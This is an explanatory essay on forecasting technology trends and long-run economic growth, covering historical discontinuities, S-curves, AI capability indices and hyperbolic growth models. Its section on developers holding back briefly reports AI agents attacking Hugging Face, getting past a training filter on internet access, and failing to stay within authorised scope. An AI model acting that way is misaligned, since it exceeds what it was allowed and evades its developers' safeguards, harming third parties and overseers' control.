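Nuclear weapons used a new physical principle. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while nuclear weapons split the atoms' nuclei, which hold far more energy. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful, even counting the weight of its casing. On these rounded figures, a jump that large would have taken about 5,600 years if explosives had kept improving by the same percentage each year. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years from fuller data, and more than 3,000 if the earlier trend was a straight line.

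AI Impacts attributes the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not to the chain reaction, which starts only above a critical mass of material. Timing also mattered. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* points out that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible, so the bomb seems to have been worth the money already by the time it became possible. A forecaster in 1940 would have learned more from the physics of uranium than from the trend in past explosives.

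The jump also depends on the measure. Building one more Fat Man-type bomb cost about \$16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, against roughly \$10,400 for a ton of TNT. These estimates are rough, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but they don't suggest a leap in explosive power per dollar.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the 1,600 or so miles across the ocean, so their speed had no effect on the record. Call the speed of the fastest ship $s(t)$, the speed of the fastest long-range aircraft $p(t)$ and the aircraft's range $R(t)$. The record for crossing the Atlantic is then

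$$v(t) = \begin{cases} s(t) & \text{if } R(t) < 1600 \text{ miles} \\ \max\{s(t),\,p(t)\} & \text{if } R(t) \ge 1600 \text{ miles} \end{cases}$$

When $R$ reaches 1,600, the record jumps from $s$ to $p$, even if all three curves are smooth. Grace calculates that the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships with enough range. By 1919, aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liner. An unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first intercontinental missile to get across was also bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone who had been following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

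The Great Eastern, a passenger steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) had no long record for all ships, so it used Royal Navy battleships as a stand-in. Compared with an exponential trend in their tonnage, the Great Eastern was 416 years early. But the battleships fit another curve better:

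$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

This is a hyperbola, so tonnage grows without limit as the denominator approaches zero, which happens in about 1869. On that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 years early by tonnage, or 13 by weight. No ship of 1858 could have been much earlier than that, because the curve reaches a ship of any size within 11 years.

Neither curve would have helped a shipbuilder much. Nobody built a longer ship until 1899, 41 years after the Great Eastern, which was far sooner than the exponential trend predicted but later than the hyperbola predicted. *Discontinuous Progress*, a separate study by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, puts the jump in length at about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure for tonnage. Brunel showed that a ship of that size was possible, but there was little demand for one. The Great Eastern lost money, never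 filled its holds and was too large for the dry docks that might have repaired it.

### What base rate to use

In AI Impacts' collection, 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one large, robust jump. This figure is closer to an upper bound than to a base rate, because the researchers sought out trends with jumps. They gathered about 90 suggestions from friends, online questions and a cash bounty, searched for abrupt-looking graphs, and then studied the promising cases that had data.

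Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list compiled without regard to jumps. He judged each one mainly from its Wikipedia entry and found big discontinuities in 12, or 24 percent. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 in 50, and rounded this up to about 10 percent. AI Impacts had studied eight technologies on his list and found robust jumps in three, so his guess of a third is reasonable. One of its researchers objected that some entries, such as robotics, contain many separate technologies, which makes a jump easier to find.

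Both studies give an average of about 0.001 large robust jumps per trend per year. At that rate, a single trend has about a 3 percent chance of such a jump in 30 years, and a group of 20 unrelated trends has about a 45 percent chance of at least one. It is therefore reasonable to leave a large jump out of the central forecast for any single trend, but unreasonable to plan as if no trend will have one.

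The rate of discontinuities also varies greatly with the type of measure. AI Impacts found 4.6 discontinuities per trend, counting the unclear ones, for product features such as ship size, and 0.7 per trend for everything else. Measures closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton one worker could clean in a day, had no large jumps. A forecaster who picks a measure that buyers care about should expect fewer surprises, although this evidence comes from only six trends.

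Changes in the growth rate were more common than large robust jumps. Grace counts 15 trends with a fairly sharp change, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour each year to rising 164, though no single record was far above the long-run trend. Grace says she made this count quickly, but if it is right, a forecaster who sees a jump should not assume that the old growth rate will return.

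### Progress that stops

A breakthrough can also be followed by a long period without further progress. The Egyptians went from the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, to a pyramid of 146.5 metres in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

Passenger flight is a more recent case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) lists the 1919 flight at 106 knots and Concorde, the supersonic airliner, at 1,035 knots in 1973. Speed grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year between those two points. At that rate, it would have reached about 3,700 knots in 2003, but that year Concorde's operators retired it and their passengers went back to subsonic jets.

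Engineers still had ways to go faster. The SR-71, a military aircraft, crossed the Atlantic at 1,569 knots in 1974. But Concorde burned a lot of fuel, and its sonic boom kept it off most routes over land, so few airlines wanted it. AI Impacts also notes that speed across the Atlantic had mattered greatly to shipping lines but seems to have become less of a goal in the age of flight. A type of aircraft from 1965 set the subsonic record in 1979, apparently in a largely unplanned attempt.

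Nuclear power fell short of its forecasts by even more. In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated the industry, expected roughly 1,000 large US reactors by 2000. Just over 100 were running that year. Slower growth in demand explains part of the error. US electricity use had doubled in the ten years before 1973, but took until about 2000 to double again. At the earlier pace, it would have grown about 6.5-fold in those 27 years, so demand accounts for roughly a factor of three in the tenfold error. Most of the remaining factor of three came from utilities cancelling reactors as construction became slower and more expensive. A forecaster who had modelled demand and construction costs separately could have noticed either problem before the number of reactors fell short.

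### S-curves and their ceilings

Forecasters often describe this kind of slowdown with an *S-curve*, which rises exponentially at first, then bends and levels off. The usual version is the logistic curve,

$$y(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ is the early growth rate and $t_0$ is the inflection point, at which the curve has reached half its ceiling and starts to slow. Long before $t_0$, the formula is almost the same as

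$$y(t) \approx \left(L e^{-kt_0}\right)e^{kt}$$

We can therefore estimate $k$ and the product in brackets from early data, but we can't tell a low ceiling reached soon from a high one reached late. The next table shows two curves with the same early growth rate of 0.5 a year. One has a ceiling of 100 and bends in year 10, while the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and bends about four and a half years later.

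| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 50 | 91 |
| 20 | 99 | 937 |

In year 4 the curves differ by about 4 percent, much less than the 15 percent yearly noise that Farmer and Lafond estimated for the cost of solar panels. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) shows the same problem in a logistic model of population growth. When the data cover only the early and middle periods, an extremely wide range of ceilings fits them.

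*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) discusses a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a series has passed a third of its ceiling. The rule helps only if the forecaster knows the ceiling from some other source. For example, the share of households that own a telephone can't exceed 100 percent. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, says that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, so it advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. This corrects for the programs' bias but isn't evidence that the true ceiling is high.

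*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's time-horizon estimates for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The curve's inflection point is June 6, 2025, and its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. As Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge, this comparison favours the logistic curve because they fitted it to minimise that error, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Squared error in the horizons themselves depends almost entirely on the few longest ones.

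Later models give a better test. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the supposed inflection, and METR put its horizon at 214 minutes, so the ceiling should be about seven hours or less. The low end of METR's range for Claude Mythos Preview, from the following spring, is 8.5 hours. METR had changed some of its tasks in between, but the horizon clearly had not levelled off. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises METR's method and refits its data, also describes the plot as showing exponential growth up to that model.

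Ge and colleagues' more interesting proposal is that AI progress is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for *reasoning*, which means training a model to work through a problem in steps. They also prove a general result about many S-curves multiplied together. The growth rate of a single logistic curve is $k(1 - y/L)$, which starts at $k$ and falls to zero. When technologies multiply each other's effects, their growth rates add, so their combined growth rate drops each time one levels off and reaches zero after the last one does.

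For growth to stay steady, new technologies have to keep arriving. If a new one appears every five years and its S-curve eventually multiplies performance by four, performance doubles every two and a half years on average. Long-distance communication behaved much like this. AI Impacts combined how much data people could send and how far into one measure, and found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate between 1840 and 2015, although the period runs from the telegraph to optical fibre. Air travel moved from propeller aircraft to jets and then to Concorde, which had no successor.

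A forecaster who extends a smooth trend is also forecasting that successor technologies will arrive. Ge and colleagues estimate that reasoning will pass its own inflection point in June 2026. Their data ended seven months before that, when by their own account reasoning was still on the early part of its curve, where estimates of a ceiling are least reliable.

### Forecasting after a break

Once a series has broken from its trend, the forecaster must decide how much of the old data to keep. Using only the data since the break avoids bias from the old growth rate, but leaves few points for estimating the new one. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann showed in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks* (2007) that keeping some data from before the break can reduce the expected forecast error.

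The random-walk model from the previous section shows why. Suppose the growth rate changed by $\delta$, and the forecaster averages the yearly changes from $a$ years before the break and $b$ years after it. With independent yearly shocks of standard deviation $K$, the expected squared error in the estimated growth rate is

$$\delta^2\left(\frac{a}{a+b}\right)^2 + \frac{K^2}{a+b}$$

Using old data increases bias (the first term) and reduces noise (the second). The table gives an example for a technology with three years of data since the break and the same yearly noise as solar panels, 0.15.

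| Years of data used | Typical error if growth changed by 0.10 a year | Typical error if growth changed by 0.30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (only after the break) | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 6 | 0.079 | 0.162 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.215 |
| 20 | 0.091 | 0.257 |

Keeping three years of old data helps after a moderate break, but the forecaster should discard all of it after a big one. However, three years of noisy data is often too little to tell which kind of break has happened.

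The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry recommend considering an *intercept correction*. The forecaster keeps the old model but adds its latest error to all future forecasts, which moves the line up or down to the current data. This works well if the series has jumped once, but it also carries any random noise in the latest value into every later forecast, and it doesn't change the slope. Farmer and Lafond's random walk makes the same adjustment automatically, because its forecasts start from the latest cost. A third approach is to average the forecasts from several windows or models. Averaging protects against choosing one very bad model, but if the break is real, the average still includes forecasts from models that no longer apply.

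These methods can give very different answers when applied to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compiles the index by combining models' results on many tests into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026.

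| Method | Points a year | Forecast for the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Old trend from GPT-4, uncorrected | 7.9 | 172 |
| Old trend with an intercept correction | 7.9 | 185 |
| Average growth from GPT-4 to Astra | 11.9 | 195 |
| Growth since the break | 15 | 202 |
| Average of the last three forecasts | | 194 |

We can rule out the uncorrected trend because it was already 14 points too low in September 2026. The choice between the other methods depends on whether the break was real and whether the faster pace will last. Some date will always divide a noisy series into a slower and a faster part, so a break found by searching past data needs confirmation from later data. Later scores provide some confirmation here. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at the old pace the best score would have been about 158 by the time Astra reached 167. That supports giving most weight to the growth since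 the break, at least for the next year or two. But if Ge and colleagues are right that reasoning is a single S-curve, the faster pace will end when that curve flattens, and 202 will be too high.

### When developers hold back

Technologies also leave their trends because people decide to slow them down. AI developers did this several times in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported that OpenAI then paused other training,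 testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Pauses this short would barely show in a long-run trend. At 15 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about 0.6 points on Epoch's index. The index records the best model from any company, so one company's pause affects it only if that company is in the lead, and only until a rival catches up. A pause would cause a structural break only if it lasted much longer, spread to most of the leading developers, or permanently raised the cost of training.

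Shelving a release holds down any measure based on public models, even though the capability exists inside the company. When the developer eventually releases that model or a successor, the public series may jump. AI Impacts' method would not count the jump as a discontinuity if it only made up for the delay, because the method subtracts the years that passed without progress.

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents did things the company had not authorised. If more capable agents cause more serious incidents, the chance of a pause will rise as the trend continues. A forecaster who assumes that pauses are equally likely at any level of capability would then underestimate the chance that the fastest paths will be interrupted.

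### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What the forecaster should do |
|---|---|
| A rival technology is improving faster than the record holder but can't yet do the whole task | Plot the rival separately, and estimate when it will cross the threshold and how good it will be by then |
| Researchers confirm a new principle with a much higher theoretical limit | Calculate what the principle allows, and check whether anyone is spending enough to build it |
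| Two results in a row land far above the trend | Fit a second line from the first of them and report both forecasts |
| The best-fitting curve becomes infinite within the forecast period | Identify which input, such as money, materials or customers, will run out first |
| Most recent progress comes from one technique | List its possible successors and how close each is to working |
| The record improves but buyers don't pay for the improvement | Forecast sales or use separately from performance |
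| Costs rise, or customers cancel orders | Rebuild the forecast from demand and cost instead of extending the total |
| Accidents lead to pauses, or governments draft new limits | Run the forecast with delays of several lengths, and ask whether rivals would stop too |

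## Extrapolating growth across economic eras

World population and economic output have grown faster as they have become larger. When a quantity's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, the quantity follows a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. No population or economy can do that, so anyone who fits such a curve has to decide the point past which its forecasts are no longer credible.

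### The doomsday equation

The clearest test of a long-run forecast with a single driver comes from Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this formula to them:

$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

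Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero in November 2026, and the paper's title gives the day as Friday the 13th. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion.

The formula follows from one assumption about growth per person. A population grows at the rate $dN/dt = aN$, where $a$ is births minus deaths per person per year. Biologists usually assume that $a$ falls as a population grows, because animals compete for food, and this produces an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people differ from fruit flies in a bottle because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then be better at overcoming natural hazards, so they let $a$ rise with $N$:

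$$a = a_0 N^{1/k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{K}{\tau^k}, \qquad a = \frac{k}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of years left until the date of infinity. The data gave $k = 0.990 \pm 0.009$, so growth per person was almost exactly proportional to population. Each doubling then takes about half of the time that remains. With 200 years left, the next doubling takes about 100 years and the one after that about 50.

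The next table compares the formula's values with the actual figures. The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993), and the 2011 figure comes from a booklet by Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021). The figures for 2000 and 2020 are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
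| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 11% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13% too high |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 66% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 | 3.4 times too high |

For three decades the formula's predictions looked accurate or, if anything, too low. *Papers on World Population*, by the systems scientist Umpleby, lists his 1987 *Science* article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, about halfway between the formula's publication and its predicted doomsday. Willms found that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model.

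The formula's failure showed up much earlier in the growth rate than in the population total. In the 1960s, the formula implied average growth of 1.6 percent a year, and population grew by 2.0 percent. In the 1970s, both figures were about 1.9 percent. In the 1980s, the formula implied 2.4 percent, but actual growth slowed to 1.8 percent. Population was already above the curve in 1960, and fast growth in the 1960s widened the gap, so population didn't fall back to the curve until the 1990s. Checking the assumption that growth per person rises with population could have revealed the failure while the forecast of total population still looked accurate.

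Falling fertility ended the trend. According to a 2020 article by David Roodman for Open Philanthropy, world population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, and women in most of the world are having fewer children while living standards rise. The formula combines births and deaths in the single number $a$, so it cannot represent parents who choose smaller families as they become richer.

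Bystroff's *Footprints to singularity* instead attributes the slowdown to a limit on how many people the planet can support. But if scarcity had been the main cause, we would expect incomes to have fallen and death rates to have risen during the slowdown. Incomes rose instead, which fits the fertility explanation better.

Von Foerster's paper projected that population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". He did not literally expect this to happen, as Time reported in 1960, and in 1962 he and his two coauthors returned to *Science* with a piece on "projections" versus "forecasts". They identified fertility as the driver that would break the trend, and proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold it to a little over two children per family. Fertility then fell a long way without any worldwide mechanism of that kind.

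They also gave the date a margin of error of plus or minus 5.5 years. They estimated this range from the scatter of past data around the curve, so it could not account for the chance that growth would stop following the curve.

### From more people to more ideas

Von Foerster's assumption described the data but had little economic explanation. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one by combining two older ideas. Thomas Malthus had argued that the available technology limits population, because better farming feeds more people until income per person falls back to near its old level. Later economists argued that a larger population contains more potential inventors. An invention is also *nonrival*, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, so a single inventor can raise output everywhere.

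In Kremer's simplest model, output depends on technology $A$, population $p$ and a fixed amount of land:

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}, \qquad y = \frac{Y}{p} = A\,p^{\alpha-1}$$

Because $\alpha$ is less than 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Population adjusts until income per person, $y$, is at a constant level $\bar{y}$, so it can grow only when technology improves:

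$$p = \left(\frac{A}{\bar{y}}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Every person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population. Writing $g$ for research productivity per person, we get

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = gp \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\dot{p}}{p} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

This is von Foerster's equation with $k = 1$. It describes a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, more ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people.

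Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back a million years. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people. The early estimates are rough, but three other data sets gave a similar relationship, with slopes between 0.50 and 0.82. At three billion people, Kremer's line predicts growth of 1.6 percent a year, not far below the 2.0 percent of the 1960s. At eight billion, it predicts more than 4 percent, about four times the actual rate.

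A correlation over time can't show that population growth led to more ideas, since technology might speed up by itself. Kremer therefore compared regions that had no contact with one another after melting ice flooded the land bridges around 10,000 BC. If larger populations produce more ideas, the largest regions should have been the most advanced when Europeans reconnected them around 1500.

| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 |
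|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australia had boomerangs and polished stone tools, and Tasmania had neither. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the odds of five regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 120. But the sample is small, and the regions differed in climate and soil as well as size. When Kremer set the model's one free parameter to match the Old World, it predicted a density of 0.056 for the Americas, about a sixth of the true figure. The comparison is decent evidence that population mattered, but weaker evidence for the exact equation.

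Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration stopped. Population can't adjust instantly, so once technology improves quickly enough, income per person starts to rise. He assumes that higher income raises population growth among the poor and lowers it among the rich, who have better-paid uses for their time and spend more on educating each child. Once incomes rise far enough, population growth falls while technology keeps improving.

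The single-driver version works for most of history and then fails badly, whereas the version with a separate equation for fertility can produce both the acceleration and its end. Population growth had already been falling for about 25 years when Kremer published, so his model explains the slowdown only in hindsight.

### Growth as a series of modes

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that total output, which kept growing after families became smaller, had followed one smooth curve. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) treats history as a few long periods, each with its own constant growth rate. Hanson fitted three of these *modes* to estimates of world output since two million BC, with an average error of 1.7 percent. The best-fitting hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and reached infinity in 2004.

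| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The 6.3-year doubling time is the pace that industry would reach on its own. Hanson's formula lets two growth modes overlap, and he estimated that the change from farming to industry was so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it in 2000. Output was then doubling roughly every 15 years.

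Hanson then supposed that the next mode would speed up growth by about as much as the last ones did. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, and dividing by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. He suggested that computers able to replace most human labour could cause such a change. He also suggested that a faster mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology, which would explain why farming and industry did not start earlier.

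The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks understates the uncertainty because it comes from only two transitions. If we treat their speed-ups as random draws from the same bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), the usual 95 percent range for the next doubling time runs from 12 years to less than an hour. Hanson also used an earlier speed-up of about 150 times, from the growth in the largest animals' brains to the growth of foraging societies. Adding it narrows the 95 percent range to between three days and eight weeks, but Hanson acknowledges that brain size and economic output aren't directly comparable.

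The choice of formula matters just as much. When Hanson added the modes together, he needed a fourth mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret. By the same reasoning, the next doubling time would be between 0.05 and 4 years. His short announcement of an earlier draft, in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), gave a range of one month to four years.

One estimate of when the next growth mode will begin is based on how much the economy grew under each earlier mode. By that measure, the industrial mode would already have ended in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting puts its end in 2067 or 2075.

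Hindcasts give mixed support. Using only data up to 1900, the simple sum of four modes predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The three-mode version, which Hanson preferred, predicted 22-fold. That version also overestimated growth in the years after he wrote. Its parameters imply that world output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, while Roodman's figures show that it doubled. Because the industrial mode has not sped up as the model predicted, there is little reason to trust the model's date or speed for the next mode.

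The idea behind the model holds up better than its numbers. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the modern period could reflect either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode. If growth accelerates continuously, a slowdown is evidence against a growth explosion. But if growth comes in modes, a century of steady growth is normal and gives little indication of when the next mode will begin.

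### Adding random shocks

Roodman tried to give the hyperbola a fairer test. He used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at \$1.6 billion in 1990 prices, calculated by multiplying an estimated four million people by a subsistence income of \$400. In Roodman's model, shocks such as the Black Death have lasting effects, as they do in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, but they also change the economy's later growth rate. One lucky century can therefore make the industrial takeoff happen much earlier.

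Roodman fitted the model and ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but it remained almost certain. In the fitted model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in $10^{69}$. The median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side.

That certainty depends on the model being right, and Roodman's own check shows that it isn't. For each date since 1600, he fitted the model only to earlier data and found where actual output ranked among the simulated outputs. If the model were accurate, these rankings would be spread evenly and at random. But output was above the 90th percentile in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and it ranked low at all four dates since 1990. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than one continuous process would suggest, which favours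 Hanson's separate modes, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

The hyperbola Roodman fitted to the data implies growth of about 9 percent a year by 2026. That is far above the 3.7 percent a year at which output grew between 2000 and 2019, when it doubled.

Other researchers who fitted hyperbolas found a wide range of dates.

| Work | Series | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 2026 ± 5.5 years |
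| Hanson's comparison curve | Output | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* | Population and output | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Roodman | Output | 2047 ± 16 years |
| Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* | Population since 1700 | 2030 |

Yakovenko finds that population stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the twenty-first century and that the projected infinity has become a peak, so he doesn't expect an explosion in 2030. He also finds hyperbolic growth only after about 1700, when people began to burn fossil fuels on a large scale. This casts doubt on whether a single law describes two thousand years of growth.

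The date also depends on which period a forecaster uses. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* puts it between 1700 and 2000 using growth from around AD 0 to 500, around 2100 using 500 to 1000, and in the late twentieth century using 1300 to 1950. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) similarly warns that the date can change substantially with the last observation. We can conclude from these fits that growth has sped up over the very long run, but not when it will next speed up.

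Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the system is unstable. Most economic models avoid them by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does. He drops that assumption in an example economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles all four over a generation, output quadruples, because twice the inputs are used twice as productively. Investing that larger output over the next generation adds four more units of each, which raises every stock from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36, a ninefold increase.

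Adding natural resources that the economy uses up to the model made the projected explosion in growth start sooner and then turn into a collapse. This one extra driver reversed the long-run forecast, even though both versions of the model showed the same kind of past acceleration.

### Nordhaus's tests

A forecaster could also look for signs that a new acceleration has begun. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses *singularity* to mean a point after which rapid progress in computing and AI sharply raises economic growth. Whether this happens depends on how easily computers and other information capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is below 1, labour becomes a bottleneck as capital accumulates. If it is above 1, capital can make up for a shortage of workers, and growth can accelerate.

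In a typical run of the model that Hanson describes in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes.

A simplified version shows how. Let $s$ be capital's share of income, and suppose the capital stock grows in step with output. Then

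$$\text{growth of output} = \frac{0.10\,s}{1-s}, \qquad \text{growth of } s = \left(1-\frac{1}{1.25}\right)\times 0.10 = 0.02$$

so capital's share rises by 2 percent of itself each year. Starting from a share of one-third, the economy develops as follows.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Output growth a year | Wage growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| 20 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
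| 35 | 67% | 20% | 16% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 72% |

These growth rates are too high for today's economy, because only part of the capital stock improves as fast as computers do. But forecasters can still look for the same pattern. Capital's share of income, productivity growth and wage growth should all rise, and capital's share should rise decades before growth becomes extreme.

Nordhaus derived six such predictions and compared them with economic data. One was that productivity growth would be accelerating, but it was slowing, according to the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?*. Another was that capital's share of income would be heading towards 100 percent. Hanson reports that the best estimates had the wrong sign for four of the six predictions. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which the forum summary interprets as not before 2100.

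This is good evidence that information technology was not already pushing the economy towards an explosion, but weaker evidence about AI. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), came out before ChatGPT, so the tests contain no data on the economic effects of language models. They also assume that the elasticity stays the same. If AI systems learned to do most jobs within a few years, capital would suddenly become a much better substitute for labour, and earlier data could not be used to predict that change.

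Productivity growth can also come late, as it did with the electric motor. Capital's share of income may be more useful to track, since in the simplified model it rises steadily from the start. A rising share wouldn't prove that explosive growth was coming, because monopoly profits or weaker trade unions could raise it too.

### Turning capital into researchers

Kremer's loop broke because richer people stopped having more children. Output kept growing, but it no longer produced a proportional increase in potential inventors. *1960* (Alexander, 2019), which credits most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, argues that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. A company would spend its revenue on computers, run AI researchers on them, and use their discoveries to earn more revenue. A new copy of an AI system wouldn't need the two decades that a person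 takes to grow up and go to school.

In the version of Kremer's model that uses Charles Jones's research equation, ideas get harder to find, so technology can keep growing at a constant rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too. The two growth rates are proportional. Kremer illustrates this with population growth of 1 percent a year and technology growth of 2 percent. If the same proportion held for AIs doing research, increasing their number by 10 percent a year would eventually make technology grow by 20 percent a year. This assumes that an extra AI doing research adds as much as an extra person did, which nobody can learn from population history.

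Tom Davidson sets out the wider economic case in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?*, published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, at which output doubles about every 2.6 years. He argues that standard growth models usually predict it once capital can replace labour very effectively, since more capital then produces more output, which pays for more capital. He also argues, without relying on any particular model, that forecasters should give some probability to growth rising again, because it has risen greatly over history for reasons economists don't fully understand.

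*The limits to explosive growth*, from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, replies that such results depend on a "knife edge". It argues that when AI replaces all labour, output depends only on things the economy can accumulate, such as machines and computers. If output is proportional to $K^{\alpha}$, where $K$ is their total amount, diminishing returns eventually slow growth when $\alpha$ is slightly below 1, but output becomes infinite when $\alpha$ is slightly above 1.

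The objection is correct about the distant future, but it matters less over the period most forecasts cover. Suppose the economy invests a constant share of its output, nothing wears out, and capital grows by 5 percent in the first year.

| $\alpha$ | Capital after 50 years (start = 1) | Capital after 100 years | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 58 | Growth keeps slowing |
| 1.0 | 12 | 148 | Growth stays at 5% |
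| 1.1 | 18 | 1,024 | Infinite after 200 years |

After 50 years, the outcomes differ by only a factor of two, so diminishing returns rule out infinite growth but still allow several decades of very fast growth. The initial growth rate matters more over that period, and it depends on how quickly AI systems can build useful capital, including more computers.

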